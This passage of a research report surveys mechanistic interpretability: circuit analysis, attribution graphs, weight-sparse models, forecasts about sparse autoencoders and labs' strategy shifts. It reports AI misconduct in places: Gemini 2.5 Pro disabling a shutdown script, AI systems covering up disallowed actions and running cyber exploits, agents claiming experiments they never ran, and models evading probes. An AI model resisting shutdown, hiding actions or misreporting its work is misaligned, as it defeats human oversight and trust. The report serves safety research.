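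A stricter test is to remove the same heads from the circuit and the whole model, then check that both get worse by the same amount. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only a sample. They found little difference when they removed random subsets, but a targeted search found subsets for which the circuit's and model's scores differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the model's score before any heads were removed.

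The circuit did help Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the share of cases where the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Mentioning John again instead had no such effect. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

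### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

A year later, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried similar tools on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* examines how the model gives the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has worked out which answer is right. Only the largest version of Chinchilla could do this. It chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version was right 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

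The tools worked well on the larger model. Each component adds its output to a running total that determines the final scores, so every component's direct contribution can be measured in a single run. 45 components, made up of 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately), accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Copying the activations of all 45 from one question to another carried over most of the model's ability to pick the right letter.

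Working out what these components do was harder. The most interesting heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that these heads pick out the letter by its place in the list, such as "the second item". They built a simplified version of the heads and tested it on altered questions. Changing the punctuation made no significant difference. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With numbers as labels, the model itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently rely on both an item's place in the list and the particular letters A to D.

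Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the months-long analysis of Chinchilla against mechanistic interpretability. It covered only the last steps of one narrow skill and did not explain how the model determines which answer is right.

### Attribution graphs

Heads and layers are large units that often do several jobs at once. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that uses dictionary features instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt:

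1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output, using only a few active features. In Anthropic's "cross-layer" version, a feature can also contribute to later layers.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the model's MLP layers. This gives a replacement model.
3. Run both models on the prompt, and add an "error node" wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret these nodes.
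4. Freeze the attention, so that each head attends to the same tokens as in the original model.
5. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones, which is now simple multiplication. If a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has weight 0.5, it contributes 2.
6. Delete the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

The error nodes and frozen attention guarantee that the replacement model gives the same output as the original on that prompt, so a matching output is no evidence that the graph is right. To test the graph, researchers have to change features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with it.

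*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The researchers asked the model to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". A weaker path leads directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

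They also found signs of planning. When Haiku wrote a rhyme for "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". They found planned words like these in about half of the poems they examined.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in these cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also chose which cases to publish. They would count a search with this method that found nothing worrying as only modest evidence that a model is safe.

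Some of the failures occur because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the question, but it doesn't show how the model recognised the right option, because that happens in the attention heads. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. Older tools had at least located the relevant heads in Chinchilla.

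Error nodes cause other failures. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the model's refusal.

The errors were also larger in the more capable model. A transcoder with 10 million features had a reconstruction error of 11.5% on a small 18-layer model, while one with 30 million features had 21.7% on Haiku. Even on the small model, the replacement model without error nodes chose the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts, although the test left out the easiest tokens. When the researchers altered features, the effects one layer later were similar in the original and replacement models, but the discrepancies grew with each further layer.

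### Why Haiku gives wrong answers to suspicious users

In the November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues describe a more complete investigation, which also covers attention. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

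A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, but the heads that normally pick out that option no longer reliably attended to it. So the model doesn't seem to have lost track of the right answer, or to have selected it and then switched to the other one at the last moment.

The researchers traced the problem to a feature that is usually active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. Together with features that detect harm, it lowers the heads' attention to the right answer. Suppressing this feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. The low score also fits interference better than deliberate deception, since guessing would score 50% and always choosing the wrong answer on purpose would score zero.

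The account is still incomplete. If the harm-detecting features draw attention away from the right answer, suppressing the main feature on the right answer should also help, but it did not do so consistently. Strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues have also not worked out how error nodes interact with the refusal feature, and Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates as preliminary.

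The most detailed public circuits in a commercial model still appear to come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024. It is therefore hard to say whether attribution graphs would work on more or fewer than one prompt in four in the far more capable models of 2026.

### Training models to be readable

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are simple from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by keeping only the largest weights in each part of the model after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had only a few connections.

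They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Performance on a task dropped severely when they removed its circuit and kept the rest of the model.

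The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and chooses two if the average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After 10 tokens, a list inside another list averages 0.2 and a simple list averages 0.1. After 100 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.02, so the model should mistake it for a simple one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the model makes this mistake on long lists, as do ordinary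 models of similar ability. Predicting a surprising failure from the mechanism is better evidence of understanding than finding a circuit that only reproduces known answers.

Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At that rate, matching a model that cost $10 million to train would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

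Making the weights sparser made circuits simpler but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits simpler and the model more capable. But the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists this problem and the extra compute required as obstacles.

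Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. They suggest building readable models about as capable as GPT-3, in the hope that frontier models contain similar circuits. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change across, the ordinary model became more likely to output the other mark. A bridged model might cover one important area of a frontier model's behaviour, such as deception.

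*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match even the sparse models' "true computations". Gao and colleagues had themselves warned that averaging out the rest of a model is an imperfect test of a circuit.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights can be interpreted across all kinds of text, not only within one task. They deleted a weight, had an AI model write a short rule for when the deletion mattered, and checked the rule on new text. Reliable rules existed for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps a great deal, but most of the nonzero weights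 still have no short rule that reliably describes when they matter.

### Is there only one circuit?

If two different circuits pass the same tests, passing them doesn't show that either is the one the model uses. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with GPT-2 small when they compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and some others. When the outputs of all heads outside the circuit were replaced with their averages, the simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's score, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. The circuit they knew was less complete therefore did slightly better on the usual test.

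Attribution graphs also depend on the tool that produces them. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features in the first layer. The merged graph is much easier to read, but its steps don't follow the order of the model's layers.

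The broad outline of a circuit may be more stable than its details. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* finds the steps from city to state to capital using neurons instead of dictionary features, so two methods with different units agree on the main steps.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested whether dictionaries recover known units. They trained a small model on children's stories so that only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer are active at a time. These neurons are easy to interpret, and about 12 of them are typically enough to reproduce a single prediction. The researchers then trained dictionaries on one layer, setting the number of features and the number active at once to the true values. The transcoders' directions had an average similarity of 0.71 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match, and the SAEs' directions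 averaged 0.47. Anthropic's choice of transcoders looks sensible, but even under these favourable conditions the transcoders only partly recovered the model's real units.

Predicting behaviour on new prompts is harder with attribution graphs than with the bracket circuit. Researchers must run the model on a prompt before they can draw the graph for it, so the graph explains an output they already have. To predict new outputs, they need connections between features that hold across many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found some for two-digit addition in Haiku, where features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 feed into features for answers ending in 5. Outside narrow areas like this, they mostly found such connections hard to understand.

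### Too many parts to read

The main obstacle on large models is the size of the explanation. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues can typically remove 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour, but the remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. People then group the nodes by hand and select the interesting paths, which loses more. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully.

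Smaller circuits may also reproduce less of the output. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a given size that best approximates the full model's output. A small part reproduced the model's most likely next tokens, but not the rest of its predictions.

Attribution graphs are also unfaithful because of error nodes and missing attention, but correcting either makes the graphs larger. A bigger dictionary reduces the error by adding features, which tend to be narrower. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features from larger dictionaries each covered fewer of these prompts. Explaining attention means considering pairs of features, one at the token a head attends from and one at the token it attends to. With 200 features at each token, a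 single pair of tokens has 40,000 feature pairs.

Compute is less of a constraint for ordinary models. Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, but Anthropic has trained one for a commercial model, and the same transcoder can be used for many prompts. When the method works, a trained researcher can get the overall picture from a graph within an hour or two. Circuit analysis is also not clearly redundant. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools such as linear probes may be enough to test a hypothesis about a mechanism, but they expect that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be harder.

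Rule extraction also stopped at small networks, mainly because faithful explanations became too long. Circuit researchers may be able to hand much of the reading to AI systems, as Gao and colleagues suggest for their sparse models. Weight-sparse training shortens the explanations but takes vastly more compute. Even on optimistic assumptions, Gao and colleagues expect it to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models.

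## How have earlier forecasts about interpretability turned out?

Researchers have made public forecasts about sparse dictionaries since 2024, and some are now old enough to check. The best documented come from Stephen Casper, a safety researcher who had long complained that interpretability papers presented hand-picked examples instead of testing their tools against baselines.

### Ten predictions about one paper

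On 5 May 2024, Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might contain and gave each a probability. The paper, on Claude 3 Sonnet, came out later that month. The table shortens his wording as preserved in *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a play-money betting market on Manifold based on the list.

| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Casper's points | Squared error |
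|---|---|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates features and find it coherent | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Strengthening or weakening hand-picked features tests what they mean | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
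| Fine-tuning through SAE features beats standard low-cost fine-tuning | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| Running a model through its SAE removes abilities the SAE never saw in training | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| The SAE flags unusual inputs because it reconstructs them badly | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
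| Finding and fixing a flaw that was not in the SAE's training data | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Making edits that nobody chose to suit the features | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| **Total** | **3.74 expected** | **3** | **−0.74** | **0.2226** |

Casper's own measure adds 1 − p points for each predicted event that happened and subtracts p points for each that didn't, where p is the probability he had given it. The paper's total is the number of events that happened minus the number he expected, 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. He concluded that the paper had underperformed.

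The Brier score, the usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Casper's score was 0.2226 / 10, or about 0.02. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25.

These results are compatible because one measures what the paper achieved and the other measures how accurately Casper predicted it. Casper's probabilities for the seven harder items add up to exactly one expected success, so the forecast was close even though the paper achieved none of them.

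Neither score is strong evidence. If the events were independent, Casper's probabilities gave a 33% chance that all seven harder items would fail, so the paper's shortfall was not very surprising. His Brier score was partly luck, since his own probabilities implied an expected score of about 0.10. He also judged the outcomes himself, and ruled that the paper had not fixed a harmful behaviour because its steering experiments had no comparison with other methods. If he had accepted them, the paper's score would have been +0.26 instead of −0.74, and his Brier score would have been 0.07.

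How the list divides is more informative than either score. A lab could achieve the first three items by choosing convenient examples, but Casper thought several of the others were useful only if the SAE beat a rival method. In May 2024 he thought this was unlikely, and he was right about that paper.

### Betting on usefulness

Traders on Manifold bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved "no" on 2 June, after its creator invited anyone who disagreed to make their case.

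This result should hardly change a forecast. Three items were already done, so a "yes" needed five of the remaining seven. If Casper's probabilities are again treated as independent, the chance of that was about 1 in 1,600. Those probabilities were for one paper, so the whole field had better odds over a year. But the market would have resolved "no" even if researchers had completed four of the seven, which would have been a remarkable year for SAEs.

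Later in 2024, Casper made eight predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This time, every prediction required the SAE, or a similar dictionary method, to perform competitively with suitable baselines. He put the chance of finding and manually fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the training data at 60%, and gave no other prediction more than 20%. In May, he had given 25% to a looser version of the harmful-behaviour prediction, which covered only Anthropic.

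Several of the eight events could happen together, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100%. The total was 165%, which means Casper expected 1.65 successes. A member of DeepMind's interpretability team thought this was too many for one paper, since a team that managed any of the eight would probably publish it at once. The team member also pointed out that "the next paper" depends on how researchers divide up their work, and recommended predictions with dates. For example, DeepMind's March 2025 report, in which SAE probes did worse than linear ones, contained none of the eight achievements. As "the next paper" it would score −1.65, although it tested only a small part of the list.

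Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had meanwhile posted a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether anyone would, within a year, use SAEs or another dictionary method on a practical task and beat the baselines. The forecast stood at 63%, and Casper thought that was too low. Recent work had impressed him, including a demonstration in which Marks and others removed gender bias from a small classifier. He also inferred from the question that Nanda's team was working on the problem.

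Nanda's team was running such tests, but SAEs did badly in both DeepMind's report and the 113-task study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which Nanda co-wrote. These results make 63% look high. But a single convincing win on another task could have been enough for a "yes", so the results don't establish that "no" was the right answer, and it would be unfair to score Casper on this question.

Knowing that talented people are working on a problem is weaker evidence than it feels, because talented people also worked on rule extraction and saliency maps. Kahneman and Tversky warned forecasters not to rely too heavily on this sort of inside information.

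Forecasts with recorded probabilities are at least better than claims made without them. In a policy paper, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told officials that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. No result described in this report supports that claim, and Anthropic's researchers were saying at the time that much work remained.

### Anthropic's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a company goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also strongly expected that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) there would be a true "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

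Amodei gave no probability of meeting the 2027 goal. Missing it would show that Anthropic had aimed too high, but not that the longer-term bet was wrong. In the same essay, he worried that there might not be enough time, because AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

"By 2027" could mean within weeks or by the end of next year. Anthropic has made progress since the essay and has used SAEs and natural-language readouts in pre-release audits. But in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that tools of this kind were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems inconsistent with reliably detecting most problems, so the target will probably be missed unless the tools improve a great deal in 2027.

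It will also be hard to tell whether this forecast comes true. Except in models whose flaws researchers planted, nobody knows how many problems there are, or therefore how many would count as "most" of them. Low coverage is another difficulty. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, and Anthropic had found about 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, which would be at most 3%.

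The need for interpretability tools has meanwhile grown. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have since tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take and have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems.

### Two labs change direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts from a safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

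Part of the explanation is that AI had changed, which brought new problems and opportunities. The rest is the team's own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. The team now thinks relying on those measures was a significant mistake, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. It learned far more from practical tests, such as its comparison of SAE probes with linear ones. SAEs also did no better than ordinary steering at suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovery, but it moved resources elsewhere because it no longer thought they were useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

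A case involving Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why simple methods appealed to the team. While solving maths problems in a computer terminal, the model learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like resistance to human control. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown came before everything else, it always complied. They had planned to consider more elaborate tools but didn't need them.

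DeepMind's team became less ambitious partly because simple methods worked so well. Anthropic's team changed its plans a year later because it wants activation-reading tools soon, in case the simple methods fail. Lindsey worries that reading a model's written reasoning will stop working. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

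Lindsey gives two other reasons. First, safety staff already need help catching misbehaviour during training and use, and anticipating how training will affect a model's alignment. There are also more incidents to investigate, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Second, a complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has turned out to be tractable. The team still does basic science, but more of it now concerns how models think and generalise than how every component fits together.

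While some researchers have become less hopeful, Cammarata writes that the outlook for mechanistic interpretability may be far better than he had feared. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. He reports that with ordinary design improvements, and no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If he is right, the field was too pessimistic. Researchers expected neurons to remain hard to interpret, and spent years developing dictionaries to make sense of them.

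OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. This suggests demand, which makes adoption more likely, but an executive's interest isn't evidence that the findings are true.

### The case for seeking full understanding

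Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary and its weight-sparse models, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares the pragmatic approach to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message reveals a little, and a programmer can piece together a misleading picture. A proper debugger, which shows the program's whole internal state, may reveal at once that several assumptions were wrong. The difference would matter most with a scheming model, which might behave exactly like an honest one in every test.

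Gao's other main argument is that future AI may look very different from today's. Someone who fixes software by toggling settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. But researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it stops working on a new kind of model.

Gao also disputes that work on full understanding lacks feedback. Suppose a feature's description is "words for bodies of water". Researchers can use the description alone to predict how active the feature should be on each token, replace the real activations with those predictions, and measure how much worse the model gets. If it gets no worse, the description captures what matters about the feature. Existing methods all score zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones and gradually tighten them. Gao admits that this creates an incentive problem, because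 a more rigorous paper may look no more impressive than a sloppier one.

Gao hopes for a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1 (2018), from which researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He concedes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible.

One critic who replied to the post argues that being certain about even one answer requires knowing about the whole model, because a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere could change that answer. Networks also contain backup components, which make partial explanations unreliable. Wang and colleagues found such components in GPT-2 small. The critic adds that someone who accepts a well-supported answer instead of a certain one is already close to the pragmatic approach.

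Gao defends the ambitious goal on different grounds. Training models against a probe or a similar signal encourages them to evade it. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and would help developers correct the underlying cause. This is a good reason to keep some people working on the problem. But Gao thinks "promising" should mean that the research could lead somewhere given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. The argument is mostly about the value of full understanding rather than when anyone will achieve it, so it is compatible with a low probability of success by the end of 2028.

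### What does a change of strategy prove?

A lab can abandon a research programme without losing confidence in it. Suppose a programme needs ten years and then has a 30% chance of success. If a team thinks there is a 50% chance of having ten years before AI becomes dangerously powerful, the programme has a 15% chance of succeeding in time. If faster AI progress lowers that 50% to 20%, the programme's chance falls to 6%, although nobody has learned anything new about the method. The alternatives may also have become more valuable, as they did for Anthropic once it had real incidents to investigate.

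The announcements are still some evidence of failure, since both teams report that full explanations proved harder than they had hoped. Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab would make this kind of change 90% of the time if a faithful account were out of reach, and 60% of the time if one were possible but slow. Someone who initially gave a faithful account a 15% chance should then lower that to about 11% after one such change, and to about 7% after a second, independent one. But these two changes weren't independent, because the labs faced the same rapid progress and had seen many of the same results, and Lindsey commented on a draft of DeepMind's post.

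Dan Hendrycks, who had argued in 2025 for spending less on mechanistic interpretability, called DeepMind's change "entirely foreseeable". He had deliberately left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research problems. He deserves some credit for that, but the omission had no probability or deadline attached, so it can't be scored like Casper's list. Another critic of the post thought DeepMind's team had drawn the wrong lesson, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that a team that demands practical results within ten years may never make such discoveries.

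A change of strategy also affects the outcome it seems to predict. Researchers who build monitors and investigate incidents have less time to work out complete circuits. This makes it less likely that by the end of 2028 there will be a circuit account that predicts a frontier model's behaviour, even if one is possible. Adoption of SAEs could increase, because these researchers now work more closely with the people who assess models before release. But they will use SAEs only where those are the quickest way to an answer, and may often prefer a probe or a natural-language readout.

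## Which differences from the past should change the forecast?

The base rates of 10 to 20% for a faithful account, and 30 to 50% for each of the easier standards, assume that sparse dictionaries and circuits are roughly similar to earlier methods. A difference from the past should raise these figures only if it would have prevented one of the past failures. For example, faster computers would not have resolved critics' objections to SHAP, because those objections apply even to a model with two inputs.

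### Checking explanations by experiment

Researchers can now change a model's internals and see whether its behaviour changes as an explanation predicts. This helps catch explanations that look right but are false, such as guided backpropagation's heat maps for untrained networks.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* shows how such a test works. The model reads "The parents" and should score "are" higher than "is". Performance is measured as the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one. Researchers pick a set of neurons as the circuit and, as with the GPT-2 name circuit, replace all other activations with their averages to see whether the circuit can still do the task. They then replace the circuit's activations instead, and the rest of the model should fail at the task.

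Suppose the measure is 5 for the intact model and 1 when every neuron is set to its average value. A circuit that scores 4.6 on its own keeps (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 90% of the difference. If the model scores 1.4 without the circuit, 10% of the difference remains. A perfect circuit would give 100% and 0%. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, about 200 neurons came close to both. The test covers only the choice between two verb forms in simple template sentences, so it doesn't show what else those neurons do.

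Researchers could have run experiments like this on older methods too. Anyone with a network in 1993 could switch off a hidden unit, and Towell and Shavlik deleted groups of connections as part of their method. Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights in 2018, Elazar and colleagues deleted properties from BERT's activations in 2020, and LIME and SHAP work by altering inputs. All four original methods therefore allowed some kind of intervention, but researchers mostly did not use it to test their explanations until the methods were already popular.

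When researchers tested explanations with experiments, they learned that the explanations were worse than they had thought. Elazar and colleagues, for instance, deleted properties from BERT's representations and found that a probe's accuracy had little to do with whether BERT used the property. Such experiments can keep a field from trusting a wrong explanation for years, but refuting an explanation does not provide a better one.

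Successful interventions can also be hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a natural-language readout in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to be planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the text to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, but some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited version had no effect. The readout evidently contained something relevant to the rhyme, but how much of the plan it captured is unclear.

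I would expect routine experiments to justify only a small increase.

 

### Letting AI agents do the reading

Rule extraction and circuit analysis both produced explanations too long for a person to read. AI agents can read far more and can also run experiments.

Goodfire's researchers used agents to study the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. An agent experiments on a neuron and writes a short description of it, and Tigges and colleagues then test the description in three ways:

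- A second model, given only the description, judges whether the neuron will fire on a passage. It is right 95% of the time when the alternative is random text.
- A model uses the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these simulated values into the network repairs 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
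- A model writes new text to activate the neuron, and it fires more strongly than on anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

This is a big improvement on the 2023 result, when an automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, according to Cammarata, who started it. But random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on passages of either kind. In 1,000 passages, the judge would flag about 50 wrongly and one correctly. A description can also be accurate about when a component fires but useless for finding out what it does. When Claude Opus 4.7 used standard descriptions to pick the influential feature from a group of similar ones, it did barely better than chance.

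AI graders can match people on narrow judgements. Two of Fraser-Taliente's co-authors judged whether each of 186 readouts showed the model suspecting a test, and they agreed with an AI grader on 97%. Checking a whole investigation is harder. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies (experiments that remove components) when their code showed they had not. The speaker proposes a system to check whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases, but nobody yet has good tools for evaluating such systems.

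*Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts that automation will work where researchers can specify the goal and verify progress automatically. Predicting a neuron's activations meets that condition because a program can compare the predictions with the real values, but finding everything dangerous in a model does not, because nobody has a complete list to check the results against. Agents therefore make long explanations much less of an obstacle, especially for the prediction proposition, which requires only that the circuit account's predictions come true, not that a human read the account.

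### Are the neurons readable after all?

If neurons have clear meanings, researchers can describe circuits in terms of the neurons themselves. That would remove the problem that confined Towell and Shavlik's method to networks whose hidden units already had names. It would also avoid the error nodes in attribution graphs, which exist because a dictionary only approximates the model.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay treats a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. He thinks most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples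 might call them unrelated.

The famous neuron for cats and cars has a similar explanation. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that it responds to a V shape that both share, according to Newsroom America's summary of the article, *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026).

Work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something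 related to the fact.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Potts calls it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Cammarata says some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. His percentages also depend on how many weak activations he counts and on what he treats as one job.

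Testingthewaters asks which texts the neuron results came from, and would like to see tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns a model must learn from the prompt. This matters because safety researchers care most about unusual inputs. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that neurons explain the image network AlexNet worse than principal components do (the directions along which activations vary most). This result is less worrying because AlexNet dates from 2012, and Cammarata blames the design of early networks for much of their untidiness.

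Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's "experts", sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens, and the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counts how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its loss within the same rise. The most useful criticism for a forecast is that larger models needed more neurons, even though the share they needed fell, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family.

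| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
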